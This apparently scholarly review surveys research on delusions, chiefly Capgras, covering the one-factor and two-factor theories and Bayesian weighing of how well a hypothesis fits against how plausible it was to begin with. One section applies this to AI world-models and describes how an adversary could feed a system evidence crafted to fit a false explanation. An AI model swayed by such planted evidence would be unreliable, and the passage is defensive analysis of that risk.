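# What clinical delusion research suggests about rejecting hypotheses that fit the evidence but are implausible

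## Hypotheses that fit the evidence and should still be rejected

A delusion is a firmly held belief that other people find unfounded and that persists despite strong contrary evidence. Delusions occur in schizophrenia, in dementia and after brain injury. Psychiatrists study them in order to treat them, and philosophers and neuropsychologists study them for what they suggest about ordinary belief. People often think of far-fetched explanations for things they notice, and they discard most of them without effort. A person with a delusion has failed to discard one, and that failure may show how people normally reject such explanations.

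The most studied example is the Capgras delusion, the belief that a lookalike has replaced someone close, often a spouse. The French psychiatrists Capgras and Reboul-Lachaux described it in 1923 in a patient they called Mme M. She believed that doubles had replaced her husband, children and neighbours, and that other doubles had then replaced those doubles, 80 times in her husband's case (Ellis and Lewis, 2001).

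*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes a man with far fewer symptoms than Mme M. DS was a 30-year-old Brazilian who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. Over the following year he regained much of his speech and intelligence, and he showed no obvious deficit on a brief test of mental function. But he maintained that his father was an impostor and, less firmly, that his mother was too. "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," he said. When the researchers asked why anybody would pretend to be his father, DS agreed that this was surprising, and guessed that his real father had hired the man to look after him and pay his bills. He never took either parent for an impostor when talking to them on the telephone.

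The impostor hypothesis has some evidence in its favour. Tests later showed that DS's body did not respond to familiar faces as other people's bodies do, and a lack of response is what we would expect if he were looking at a stranger. Yet most people who felt oddly cold towards their father would not conclude that he was somebody else. Hirstein and Ramachandran ask why the patient doesn't simply think that this is his father and the warmth has gone. That explanation covers the same facts without assuming that someone hired a double.

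### What counts as a delusion

*Delusion* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) sets out two descriptions of delusions from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. The glossary defines a delusion as a false belief, based on a mistaken inference about external reality, that the person keeps even though almost everyone else disagrees and the proof against it is obvious. It excludes beliefs that the person's culture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. Elsewhere, the fifth edition (2013) describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting ..." and does not mention falsity.

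Critics have attacked nearly every clause of the glossary definition, most often the requirement that the belief be false. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay repeat an example from the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers: a person with a delusion of jealousy remains deluded even if the spouse really is unfaithful. Obvious proof that a delusion is false is often unavailable too, since it is hard to say what would count against the claim that an invisible agent controls one's movements. "External reality" is too narrow because some delusions concern the patient's own mind, and many patients' conviction wavers from week to week. Sullivan-Bissett questions the exemption for shared beliefs because it rules out group delusions by definition, however the group came by its belief.

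Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs at all. People with the Capgras delusion seldom look for the missing spouse, which is odd if they believe a stranger has replaced the spouse. Gregory Currie has proposed that such patients imagine something and mistake the imagining for a belief. Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, reply that people count superstitions and prejudices as beliefs even though these also resist evidence, and that fear or lack of motivation may keep a person from acting on a sincere belief. Their reply seems sufficient for the purpose of screening hypotheses, since DS asserted the hypothesis and defended it for two years, whatever state he was in.

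A definition of delusion based on conviction, lack of grounds and persistence avoids most of these objections. Leaving out falsity loses little, because a reasoner can reach the truth about such things only through evidence. If something has gone wrong, the fault is in how the reasoner handled that evidence.

A monothematic delusion concerns a single theme, and the person may report no other unusual belief. Polythematic delusions cover several themes, which are often connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives the example of someone who believes that aliens control his actions and are also taking over other people's bodies. Theorists have preferred to study monothematic delusions, presumably because a single fault is easier to see in someone who reasons well about everything else. Such patients may be rarer than the theories suggest. In *Cognitive neuropsychiatric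 analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019) searched the records of a mental health service in North London and found 34 people with the Capgras delusion, 25 of whom had other delusions.

### Identifying a face and responding to it

Recognising someone by sight has at least two components. One is identifying the face, which brings to mind who the person is. The other is a response of the autonomic nervous system, which controls sweating and heart rate without conscious effort and reacts more strongly to a familiar face than to an unfamiliar one. Researchers measure this response by applying a small voltage across two fingers and recording how well the skin conducts. Arousal pushes sweat up the ducts, and because sweat conducts electricity, conductance rises to a peak between one and five seconds after the face appears.

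Brain damage can separate recognising a face from the bodily response to it. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces they used to know, yet in some of them those faces still produce a larger skin response than strangers' faces do. In 1990 Ellis and Young proposed that the Capgras delusion is the reverse of this condition. The patient identifies the face but lacks the bodily response. They predicted, before anyone had tested it, that Capgras patients would not respond more to familiar faces than to strangers' faces.

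In 1997, Ellis and three colleagues published a test of five psychiatric patients with the Capgras delusion, five psychiatric patients without it, and five healthy people. Both comparison groups responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. A repeated loud tone affected the Capgras patients as much as the healthy group, so a generally sluggish nervous system is an unlikely explanation.

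The same year, Hirstein and Ramachandran showed DS photographs of himself, his family, celebrities and strangers. His average skin conductance responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces were 0.12 and 0.03 microsiemens in the first session, 0.64 and 0.55 in the second, and 0.46 and 0.72 in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant, whereas five of six student volunteers showed a significant one. DS saw only three to seven familiar faces per session, and in the first he responded more to familiar faces, as people ordinarily do, so his results alone would prove little. But in *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (2009), Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton count four studies, including this one, that found the same lack of a significant difference. DS could still identify faces. He recognised Clinton and Einstein, and in 14 of 16 trials he judged correctly whether two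 photographs showed the same stranger.

An older model of face recognition had two separate pathways from the brain's visual areas, one for identity and one for emotional significance. Breen and colleagues objected that the second pathway guides movement and plays no part in recognising things. They proposed instead that a single pathway recognises the face and then feeds two parallel stages, identification and an emotional response that depends on the amygdala. In either model, an injury could abolish the emotional response and leave identification intact.

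The content of the delusion seems to match the missing response quite closely. DS accepted his parents on the telephone, whereas Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, propose that another patient had Capgras delusion for voices only. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that the delusion involves close relatives because people expect to feel warmth toward them but not toward the postman.

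In seven of the 34 London cases, the patient believed that someone other than a relative or partner had been replaced. A lost response to familiar faces could still explain such a belief about friends or neighbours, and *What is Capgras delusion?* (2022) extends the term to acquaintances, pets and even possessions because they are familiar too. But one of the seven patients believed that the police had been replaced, and another believed this of the population of Great Britain. A lost response to familiar faces cannot explain a belief about people the patient has never met.

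It is also unclear whether patients feel that the response is missing. Coltheart and his co-authors think they don't, because people are unaware of their autonomic nervous systems. In their view, the first thing the patient is aware of is the thought "That isn't my wife", so they write of abnormal data where others write of abnormal experience. The term "anomalous data" can cover either the abnormal experience or the unconscious signal that a delusional hypothesis would explain. The London records slightly support their view. Of the 13 patients whose notes gave a reason for the belief, only two mentioned a sense of unfamiliarity, while six pointed to some physical difference in the impostor. But clinicians did not write those notes to settle this question.

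### How well a hypothesis fits, and how likely it was to begin with

Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, is the step from puzzling data to a hypothesis that would account for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of coming down to the kitchen in the morning, finding a used plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and concluding that a housemate had a midnight snack. The evidence does not prove this, because a burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have arranged the table to make you think someone had a snack.

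The rule is to accept the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do, but it is unclear what "better" means. If it means only that the hypothesis leads us to expect the evidence, a staged snack explains all the crumbs as well as a real one. Philosophers therefore add other criteria, such as simplicity and agreement with what we already know, though they have had trouble defining them.

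Coltheart and his co-authors restate the rule in terms of probability. The fit of a hypothesis becomes its likelihood: how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Its general plausibility becomes its prior, the probability it had before the evidence came in. Bayes' theorem combines the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H once the evidence is in. Writing this out for two rival hypotheses and dividing one line by the other removes P(E), which is the same in both, and leaves the odds form:

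P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = (P(H1) / P(H2)) × (P(E | H1) / P(E | H2))

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at breakfast. A house fire would set it off nine times in ten and burning toast three times in ten, so fire fits the evidence three times better. But in this household, burning toast is 600 times as common as a house fire. The prior odds of fire against toast are 1 to 600, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the posterior odds are 1 to 200, so fire should be rejected even though it fits better. Even if a fire were certain to trigger the alarm, the odds would only rise to 1 to 180. Accepting the fire hypothesis would require evidence that burning toast explains badly, such as visible flames.

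Coltheart and his co-authors point out that David Hume's argument about miracles has the same form. A miracle would explain very well why a witness reports one, but the report should still not persuade us, because the prior probability of a miracle is so low.

The impostor hypothesis fits DS's evidence better, perhaps much better, than the hypothesis that the man is his father and nothing has changed, since a father's face ought to produce a response. But it has no clear advantage in fit over the hypothesis that the man is his father and the accident has altered DS's reactions, so the choice between those two depends on the priors. Head injuries that change people are much more common than perfect doubles. However, the formula can only compare hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and DS may never have considered that the accident had changed him. Researchers disagree about what went wrong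 at this point. Two-factor theorists hold that a delusion requires a fault in belief evaluation (whatever process accepts or rejects a candidate hypothesis) as well as anomalous data, while others have put numbers into the formula to see whether patients give fit too much weight.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

An AI system that plans needs a world-model, an internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict what will happen and choose what to do. If its designers have it select the world-model that best fits its observations, it can make the error in the smoke-alarm example, and a worse one when somebody else can influence those observations. A promoted explanation is a false hypothesis that some agent has worked to make a reasoner accept. The housemate who lays out the crumbs is promoting one. DS's father also promoted one, with kind motives, when he told his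 son that the man of the past weeks had indeed been an impostor, that he had sent the impostor away to China, and that he himself was the real father. The story fit both what DS believed and the man he saw, and DS repeated it to the researchers. A week later he said the impostor was back. In the ordinary Capgras case, an injury produces the anomalous data and nobody intends the result. Someone who promotes an explanation can choose the evidence to fit the hypothesis, so a good fit is easy to produce and is correspondingly weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. The promoter should have less influence over the system's prior, provided the system formed it earlier and from sources the promoter did not control.

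## The view that a separate evaluation process rejects implausible hypotheses

Two-factor theorists hold that people think of explanations with one process and decide whether to believe them with another, and that illness or injury can impair the second process while the first works normally. Robyn Langdon, Max Coltheart, Martin Davies and their colleagues have developed this theory since the late 1990s. Even opponents treat it as the leading view. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* describes it as probably "the current orthodoxy", although one of the paper's authors has argued elsewhere that the case for a second factor is unmotivated.

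### What brought the idea to mind, and why did the patient accept it?

In *Explaining Delusional Belief*, Coltheart proposes that we understand a delusion once we can explain what first brought the idea to the patient's mind and why the patient accepted it despite so much evidence against it.

William James, in 1890, and the psychologist Brendan Maher, in 1974, both thought that a delusion is a patient's theory about a strange experience, reached by normal reasoning. Coltheart adopts their account of how the idea arises. For example, a man who lacks the usual response to his wife's face gets the idea that she is a stranger.

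Coltheart and colleagues take the form of this inference from C. S. Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the concept of abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact D. If a proposition P were true, D would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that P is true. They call such an inference legitimate whenever P would lead us to expect D, even if P is bizarre or impossible, so legitimacy in this sense depends only on the likelihood. The inference yields a candidate for belief, and plausibility matters only when the person evaluates that candidate.

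James and Maher stopped there. Two-factor theorists think a healthy person would then reject the impostor hypothesis because it is so implausible, because the wife protests that she is herself, and because friends and doctors agree with her. They conclude that a patient who keeps the hypothesis has a second impairment, in evaluating beliefs.

### People who have the anomalous data and no delusion

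The main argument for a second impairment comes from comparing patients. In 1995 Tranel, Damasio and Damasio described four patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, which lies low in the frontal lobes near the midline. Like people with the Capgras delusion, these patients responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but none of them was delusional.

If the missing response were enough to cause the Capgras delusion, these four people should have had it. Coltheart and colleagues still think the missing response contributes to the delusion, because the delusion's content matches it so closely. In their view, the missing response suggests the impostor hypothesis, and Capgras patients have a further impairment that stops them from rejecting it.

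That last step is the weakest, because the comparison shows that a missing response is not sufficient for the delusion but doesn't show what else is needed. One-factor theorists reply that the two groups may have different experiences. Coltheart accepts that the theory needs some independent sign of impaired belief evaluation. Without one, the only evidence for the impairment would be the delusion it is meant to explain.

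Coltheart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to five other delusions. For each delusion, they look for anomalous data that would suggest the belief, then for people who have the same data but no delusion. They expect the first impairment to vary between delusions, since it determines what the patient believes, and the second to be present in all of them.

| Delusion | Proposed anomalous data | People with similar data and no delusion |
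|---|---|---|
| Capgras: a lookalike has replaced someone close | Familiar faces produce no more bodily response than strangers' faces | Four patients with ventromedial frontal damage |
| Fregoli: people the patient knows are following in disguise | Strangers' faces produce a strong bodily response | A patient with left-hemisphere damage who found strangers' faces highly familiar |
| Cotard: the patient is dead | Nothing produces a strong bodily response | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
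| Mirrored-self misidentification: the person in the mirror is a stranger | Impaired face perception, or an inability to understand mirrors | Patients with either impairment |
| Alien control: someone else moves the patient's body | Feedback from a movement does not match what the brain expected | A patient who gets no sensory feedback from movement |
| Somatoparaphrenia: the patient's left arm belongs to someone else | The arm will not move | Many patients with left-sided paralysis |

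Coltheart and colleagues admit that the accounts of Fregoli and Cotard delusion are largely speculative. Ramachandran and Blakeslee had guessed that Fregoli patients respond too strongly to strangers, and normal skin responses in these patients would refute the Fregoli account. Langdon, with other colleagues, has since argued that Fregoli delusion has a different origin. Cotard delusion can be compared with pure autonomic failure, in which the skin does not respond even to a loud noise or a sudden touch, yet patients don't think they are dead. But this disease mainly affects nerves outside the brain, so their emotional reactions may be much closer to normal than those of a Cotard patient.

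The evidence is better for the delusion that one's reflection is someone else, because clinicians tested the delusional patients themselves. One of them, FE, had trouble perceiving faces, so the face in the mirror would not have matched his memory of his own. Another, TH, had mirror agnosia and treated mirrors as windows. When someone held an object over his shoulder so that he could see it only in the mirror, he tried to reach into the mirror or around it. A person seen through a window is standing somewhere else and so cannot be oneself. Other patients have one of these impairments but still recognise their own reflections. The two impairments may not explain every case, either. *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing* reports that the delusion affects roughly 2–7% of people with Alzheimer's disease and can occur in patients who still recognise other people's reflections.

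A 29-year-old typist with the alien control delusion described herself as a puppet on "cosmic strings". The psychologist Chris Frith proposed in 1992 that the brain predicts the sensations a movement will produce and compares them with the sensations that arrive. On his account, a person experiences a movement as their own when the two match, and if the comparison fails, the movement seems to have come from elsewhere. The patient without the delusion had lost all sensory feedback from movement, and so could not make the comparison either. Her anomaly was not quite the same as the typist's, though, because a signal that contradicts a prediction may suggest an outside agent, while a missing signal may not.

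Left-sided paralysis provides the most patients for comparison. Many people whose left arm is paralysed after a right-hemisphere stroke say that the arm is theirs and that brain damage stops it moving. Patients with somatoparaphrenia say that the arm belongs to someone else, perhaps the examiner. Coltheart and colleagues predict that the damage extends into the right prefrontal cortex only in the delusional patients.

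Some paralysed patients have a different delusion, that they can still move the arm. This belief is not outlandish, since almost everyone can move their arms and the patient could too until the stroke. Coltheart's group suggest that these patients can no longer feel whether the arm is moving, and that impaired belief evaluation prevents them from learning by looking that it is still. If so, belief evaluation has to discard old beliefs that have become false as well as reject new false ones.

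The second factor need not be an injury either. Ten people who believed that aliens had abducted them described waking up paralysed, with odd sensations and a feeling that creatures were in the room. Such episodes are fairly common, and most people who have them don't blame aliens. The ten also held various New Age beliefs, and Coltheart and colleagues suggest that these were the second factor, because the abduction hypothesis fitted in with them. This seems plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the second factor can be either a damaged evaluation process or a working one that starts from unusual beliefs, theorists will nearly always be able to find a second factor.

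### Eight steps from a surprise to a belief

For a long time, two-factor theorists described the second factor only in general terms. Wilkinson complained in *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* (2016) that they struggled to say anything tangible about it. In *How unexpected observations lead to new beliefs* (2021), Coltheart and Davies offered a more detailed model based on Peirce's work. Its eight steps would run as follows for a man who might develop the Capgras delusion.

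1. He observes something he did not expect: his wife's face produces no bodily response.
2. He thinks of a hypothesis: this woman is a stranger.
3. He assesses whether the hypothesis, if true, would help him understand the surprise. It would.
4. He judges whether the hypothesis is worth pursuing.
5. He works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were. A stranger would not know what his wife said to him on their honeymoon.
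6. He tests these predictions by experiment, by observation, or against what he already knows.
7. He considers the predictions in the light of the evidence. The woman does know about the honeymoon, so he should reject the hypothesis.
8. If the hypothesis survives, he adopts it as a belief.

The first step depends on an idea that Coltheart (2015) quotes from his own earlier work. People constantly use an internal model of the world to predict what they will experience next, and an event the model did not predict is a sign that some belief in the model needs fixing. Steps two to four generate a hypothesis, and steps five to seven evaluate it.

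Coltheart and Davies place the fault at step seven. Part of their evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which people have to revise an interpretation as evidence turns against it. Case histories suggest the same conclusion. The patient gets through the first four steps much as anyone would, and his family and doctors then largely carry out the next two for him by asking how an impostor could know so many details of his past and why everyone else thinks she is his wife. He keeps the hypothesis even with its predictions and the contrary evidence in front of him.

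Some patients may never reach step seven. Peirce allowed that a person might believe a promising hypothesis without testing it. Someone who never evaluated an idea would look much like someone who evaluated it badly, at least until other people argued with him.

Another difficulty is that a patient can protect a hypothesis by adding to it, for example by supposing that the impostor knows about the honeymoon because she has studied the wife. DS did something like this when he guessed that his real father had hired the double. Each addition makes the predictions fit the evidence again but makes the whole story less probable. Someone who only compared predictions with evidence would not notice this drop in probability. To reject the extended story, the person must also consider how likely it was to begin with. Coltheart and other colleagues had proposed in 2010 that belief evaluation follows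 Bayes' theorem, which takes this into account.

### Why the patient does not believe everything

If belief evaluation is impaired, we might expect the patient to accept all sorts of odd ideas. Wilkinson likewise argues that a general fault in reasoning should show up everywhere, but several of these patients are strikingly normal outside the delusion.

Coltheart and colleagues reply that the process is impaired but still partly works. Most odd ideas occur to a person briefly, and even a weakened process can dismiss them. But the impostor hypothesis returns every time the man sees his wife and his body fails to respond to her. On this view the delusion should come and go, and in some patients it does. Relatives argue until the patient gives up the belief, then stop arguing. The missing response continues, so the belief comes back. This would also explain why DS relapsed within a week of accepting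 his father's story.

Coltheart's group also cite a treatment for somatoparaphrenia in which a doctor puts cold water into the patient's left ear. The patient may then accept for some hours that the paralysed arm is his own, before the delusion returns. Imaging studies show that cold water in the left ear activates the right hemisphere, including part of the right prefrontal cortex. Coltheart's group infer that the water temporarily improves belief evaluation, which would be impossible if the patient had lost that process entirely. But the water also stimulates the balance system, which contributes to the sense of where one's body is. It may therefore have changed how the arm felt, removing the anomalous data without improving belief evaluation.

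They offer three guesses about why some patients have many unrelated delusions: the patient may have several sources of anomalous data, an evaluation process so badly damaged that it rejects almost no hypotheses, or anomalous data that fit several hypotheses at once.

### The search for the evaluation process in the brain

Since the theory needs an independent sign of impaired belief evaluation, its supporters have looked for brain damage that all delusional patients share, mostly in the right frontal lobe and particularly in its upper outer part, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Gerrans (2014) argues in *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* that people need the circuits there to challenge thoughts prompted by anomalous experiences, and that dreams and delusions both involve a failure to challenge such thoughts.

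An early review by Feinberg and Shapiro covered 26 Capgras patients with signs of a physical cause. Most had damage on both sides of the brain, but damage to only one side was much more often on the right. FE and TH, the two patients who misidentified their own reflections, performed normally on tests of left-hemisphere function and poorly on tests of right-hemisphere function, though the tests could not locate the damage more precisely.

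*Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* (Schroeter, Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) reports the rare case of a patient who was scanned before and after the delusion appeared. She had a form of Alzheimer's disease that mainly affects vision. Between two scans 14 months apart, she began mistaking her husband for a stranger for about an hour a day, until her children or a friend vouched for him by telephone. Compared with scans of 42 healthy people, hers showed new tissue loss in the right middle frontal gyrus and in the right posterior cingulate region, towards the back of the brain. The location fits the two-factor theory, but the timing proves little because both areas had been shrinking gradually for years. She also had trouble recognising faces long before the delusion began, and by the last visit she scored 4 out of 30 on a brief test of mental function.

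Darby and colleagues (2017) examined 17 brain lesions that had caused delusions of misidentification. The lesions were in different places, so they used scans of healthy people to find which other regions each damaged site normally works with. All 17 sites had connections to a region that is active when things seem familiar, and 16 had connections to a right frontal region that is active when something violates a person's expectations. This could explain how a single injury produces both impairments. McKay (2019), in *Measles, Magic and Misidentifications*, calls the study compelling independent evidence for two factors. Corlett (2019), a psychiatry researcher at Yale, says it was not conclusive and cites a commentary that McKay had co-written. The frontal finding may also not support Coltheart and Davies's account, because noticing that an expectation has failed is the first of their eight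 steps and the fault they propose is in the seventh.

A more direct test would be to disrupt the region in healthy people and see whether they accept things they would otherwise reject. Coltheart and another group tried something close to this in 2018, using magnetic pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They reasoned that hypnosis works by weakening belief evaluation, so the pulses should make people easier to hypnotise. As predicted, pulses to the right side had this effect on an objective measure, while pulses to the left side did not. However, going along with a hypnotist is not the same as accepting a bizarre explanation of one's own experience.

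Most of this evidence comes from cases that someone chose to write up, and ordinary psychiatric records show a different pattern. Currell and colleagues found brain scan results for only seven of their 34 Capgras patients in North London. Five scans were abnormal, mostly with the diffuse changes of ageing or dementia. Only one showed a local abnormality, near the top of the frontal lobe, and the report did not record the side. An earlier search of South London records found 84 cases, also without a predominance of right-sided damage. The seven North London scans were CT, which misses lesions that MRI would detect, so they are weak evidence that the right frontal lobe was intact.

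Across the two series (118 cases), most patients also had other delusions, and within six months 23 of the 34 in North London had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder. Two-factor theorists designed their account for single-theme delusions with a neuropsychological cause, so they can reasonably exclude many of these patients, but the theory then covers fewer people with the Capgras delusion than its reputation suggests. Currell and colleagues propose a test for another group that is hard for the theory to explain, the 16 of the 118 patients who misidentified only people other than relatives and partners. If the missing response explains only delusions about familiar people, patients who misidentify only strangers should respond normally to familiar faces, though such patients may be too rare for anyone to run the test.

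### Corlett's challenge

Tranel and Damasio had already described the four ventromedial patients in a 1994 paper. Corlett thinks two details in that paper undermine the two-factor theory. The patients failed to respond to almost all psychologically significant pictures, whereas the theory requires a failure specific to familiar faces. Some of them also had damage to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which two-factor theorists had linked to belief evaluation, but were not delusional.

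McKay replies that Langdon and Coltheart had discussed the first problem at length in 2000 and had gone on to other cases they found more convincing. On the second, he says that only two of the four patients had the damage in question. He adds that most two-factor theorists had named a broader area, such as the right frontal cortex, and that the dorsolateral region is so large that an injury there might miss the relevant circuits. He also notes that the two objections conflict, because if the four patients lack the first factor, we would not expect them to have the Capgras delusion, whether or not their belief evaluation is impaired.

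Corlett seems to be right about the faces. In his rejoinder, Corlett (2019) asks why two-factor theorists kept using the four patients for 19 years if they knew of the problem, and McKay's reply doesn't really answer that. A general lack of response is closer to what Coltheart's group suppose about Cotard delusion, so the four patients might be a better comparison for people who believe they are dead. The argument survives without them, but the best-known delusion supports it less well, and it has to rely on other pairs, of which the paralysed patients and the people with trouble perceiving faces or mirrors are the most convincing.

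The objection about location weakens the independent evidence for the theory more than the theory itself, since McKay can fairly say that nobody had made the theory depend entirely on one region. But if damage anywhere in the right frontal lobe counts in favour of the theory, and damage there without a delusion doesn't count against it, then the location of the damage cannot provide the independent sign that Coltheart asked for.

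Corlett has a rival theory based on prediction error, the difference between what someone expected and what they observed, which he treats as a signal that drives learning. He and others have found that this signal is abnormal in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of people with psychosis, whatever their delusions are about. He asks whether two-factor theorists would count this abnormality as the first factor or the second. It seems to be the first because it concerns surprise, but it occurs in the brain region where they had located the second. He also argues that beliefs can alter perception. If they can, a fault in belief evaluation might produce both the anomalous experience and the delusion, so a second impairment would not be needed.

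Corlett's complaint that the theory lacks comparison patients for the Fregoli and Cotard delusions is only partly fair. Coltheart's group had named some for both, but lacked evidence that the delusional patients have the proposed anomaly. Corlett had also been more favorable to the theory a few years earlier. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (2016), which he co-wrote, calls the argument for two factors "compelling" and treats the conflict with prediction-error theory as more apparent than real.

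Corlett offered to help settle some of this by giving patients with single-theme delusions after brain damage the same learning tasks he uses with psychotic patients, with both sides registering their predictions in advance. The philosopher Nie (2019), in *Challenges or misunderstandings?*, defended the theory against Corlett's objections to its logic, which McKay had mostly not addressed. By 2025 the argument had moved to whether the theory needs its second factor. Nie (2025), in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, compares the two-factor theory with Maher's in reply to Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof, who think anomalous experience is enough to explain delusions.

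## The view that ordinary reasoning would accept the same hypotheses

One-factor theorists hold that people with delusions evaluate beliefs much as everyone else does, but have to make sense of experiences that most people never have. On this view, a healthy person who had the same experience might well reach the same conclusion.

### Maher's argument

Maher defended this position for about thirty years. He thought patients form delusions by the same kind of thinking scientists use to form theories, and keep them for similar reasons. Scientists often keep a theory after their colleagues think the evidence is against it, without being regarded as ill.

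In Maher's account, the search for an explanation starts when an unexpected perception produces a vague feeling that something is significant. Nie (2023), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion*, repeats an example from Maher's life. The day after Maher shaved off his beard, a colleague noticed that something about him was different but wrongly decided that it was his tie. Maher thought that in a delusion the feeling arises although nothing outside has changed, so the person looks for a change that isn't there.

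For weeks, a man's wife might seem like a stranger every time he looks at her. His friends assure him that she is his wife, but they don't have his experience. Maher argued that to believe them, he would have to trust other people's senses over his own, which few people do readily. He can't reason the experience away, any more than he could a pain. Believing that she isn't his wife may also have ended a frightening period in which nothing made sense, and he would be reluctant to return to that.

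As evidence, Maher cited an experiment that Torsten Ingemann Nielsen published in 1963. Participants moved a hand while watching what seemed to be that hand, but in some trials the hand they saw did not move as theirs did. Only two of the 28 guessed that an artificial hand was involved. Many of the others gave explanations that sounded delusional, such as that they were hypnotised or that an outside force was controlling the hand. But offering an odd explanation to an experimenter differs from believing it for years, and two-factor theorists think only the lasting belief requires a second impairment.

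### What would count as a second abnormality

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) give the fullest recent defence of Maher in *The clinical significance of anomalous experience in the explanation of monothematic delusions*. They distinguish three senses in which someone's reasoning might be called abnormal. Reasoning is statistically abnormal if it is rare, functionally abnormal if it falls outside the range that has been equally adaptive in evolution, and irrational if it departs from the standards of good reasoning.

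Something can be abnormal in one of these senses and not in the others. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, yet that is what sperm evolved to do. A person's reasoning may be unusual because it is better than most people's. Irrationality is common, and Maher listed the Bermuda Triangle, flying saucers and spoon-bending among the things healthy people believe in.

Showing that a patient reasons badly therefore does not establish a second factor. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett read two-factor theorists as claiming that belief evaluation has malfunctioned in a rare way. A patient who dismisses everything his family says is irrational, but so is someone who admits that the facts suggest their partner is abusive and still can't believe it. In *The Everyday Irrationality of Monothematic Delusion* (2023), Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett argue that many single-theme delusions involve less irrationality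 than everyday self-deception does. In *Monothematic delusions are misfunctioning beliefs* (2024), Sullivan-Bissett attributes delusions to belief mechanisms that are in working order but operate in abnormal conditions.

They treat brain damage in the same way. An injury can change someone's personality and still leave it within the normal range, so frontal damage might change how a person reasons without making the reasoning abnormal. It's fair to say that a scan showing damage doesn't prove that reasoning is abnormal. Sullivan-Bissett goes further and compares the damage to oxygen, which every delusion also requires but nobody counts as a factor. That comparison seems poor, because everyone has oxygen, whereas the damage might distinguish people who have delusions from people who don't.

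Sullivan-Bissett also requires a second factor to be found only in people with delusions. This is too strict, because according to the two-factor theory, a person could have impaired belief evaluation but no delusion if no anomalous data had ever suggested one.

Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett suggest that reasoning is abnormal if it resists correction much more than we would expect from the general population, given the same experiences. Some patients seem to fall within the normal range. LU, who believed she was dead, gave up the belief after someone pointed out that she could move and dead people could not. MF accepted his wife again when someone asked him why the woman was wearing a wedding ring with his wife's initials. Other patients are never persuaded by such arguments. We can't apply the test to them because nobody knows how stubborn healthy people would be after months of the same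 experience.

### Why some people with the experience have no delusion

Two-factor theorists rely on patients who have the anomalous data but no delusion. Maher replied that these patients' experiences probably differ from those of people with delusions, which are more intense, last longer and recur more often. The philosopher Sam Wilkinson added that the four patients with ventromedial damage had injuries in a different place from those typical of the Capgras delusion.

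Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett have another reply, which would work even if the experiences were identical. They do not claim that an anomalous experience would cause a delusion in everyone. People differ in how suspicious they are, how much weight they give their own senses, and how they feel about the person concerned. For example, a patient called RY believed that an impostor had replaced his father, whom he had had trouble trusting even before his accident. Such differences are common among healthy people and could explain why one person accepts the impostor hypothesis and another does not.

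In 2001, Davies and colleagues objected that people with delusions accept implausible explanations "even when better explanations are available" (quoted in iCog's *Delusions as explanations*). The better explanation here is that the patient's own reactions have changed. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett reply that believing this is more radical than it sounds. If a man's perception is unreliable, many of his other beliefs are in doubt. If only his response to his wife has failed, he has no idea why, whereas an impostor would explain his changed reaction directly. They think reasonable people could disagree about which conclusion to draw.

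They also argue that the impostor hypothesis becomes more probable as the experiences accumulate. Suppose the man starts out thinking it a million times more likely that nothing has changed than that an impostor has replaced his wife, and that he is ten times as likely to feel no warmth if she is an impostor. If each meeting counts as fresh evidence, six meetings without warmth make the two hypotheses equally likely. But even a hundred such meetings wouldn't favour an impostor over an illness that had changed his reactions, since either would make every meeting feel cold. So the argument explains why a patient might stop believing that nothing has changed, but not why he settles on an impostor.

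### Alien abduction

Sullivan-Bissett (2020), in *Unimpaired Abduction to Alien Abduction*, discusses people who believe aliens have abducted them, a bizarre belief that they form without any known impairment. Estimates of their number range from several thousand worldwide to 3.7 million in the United States alone.

The belief often starts with sleep paralysis, in which a person wakes before the normal immobility of rapid eye movement sleep has worn off. One woman felt herself levitating and saw three beings at the foot of her bed. In a survey of 870 university students, 22.5% had experienced sleep paralysis with hallucinations.

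Few people know that this happens, so the true explanation seldom occurs to them. Some dismiss the episode, but others read about similar experiences and find a therapist who favours the abduction explanation. Under hypnosis they then "remember" a spaceship and medical experiments. They seem sincere. When researchers played them recordings of their own accounts, they reacted more strongly than patients with post-traumatic stress disorder did to accounts of their traumas.

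Psychologists have found no convincing evidence that serious mental illness is more common among these people. They score higher than others on tests of magical thinking and of absorption in imaginary experiences, but many people with high scores don't hold the belief. Sullivan-Bissett concludes that a strange experience and ordinary variation in thinking are enough to produce the belief, and that researchers should explain other delusions the same way until they have a reason not to.

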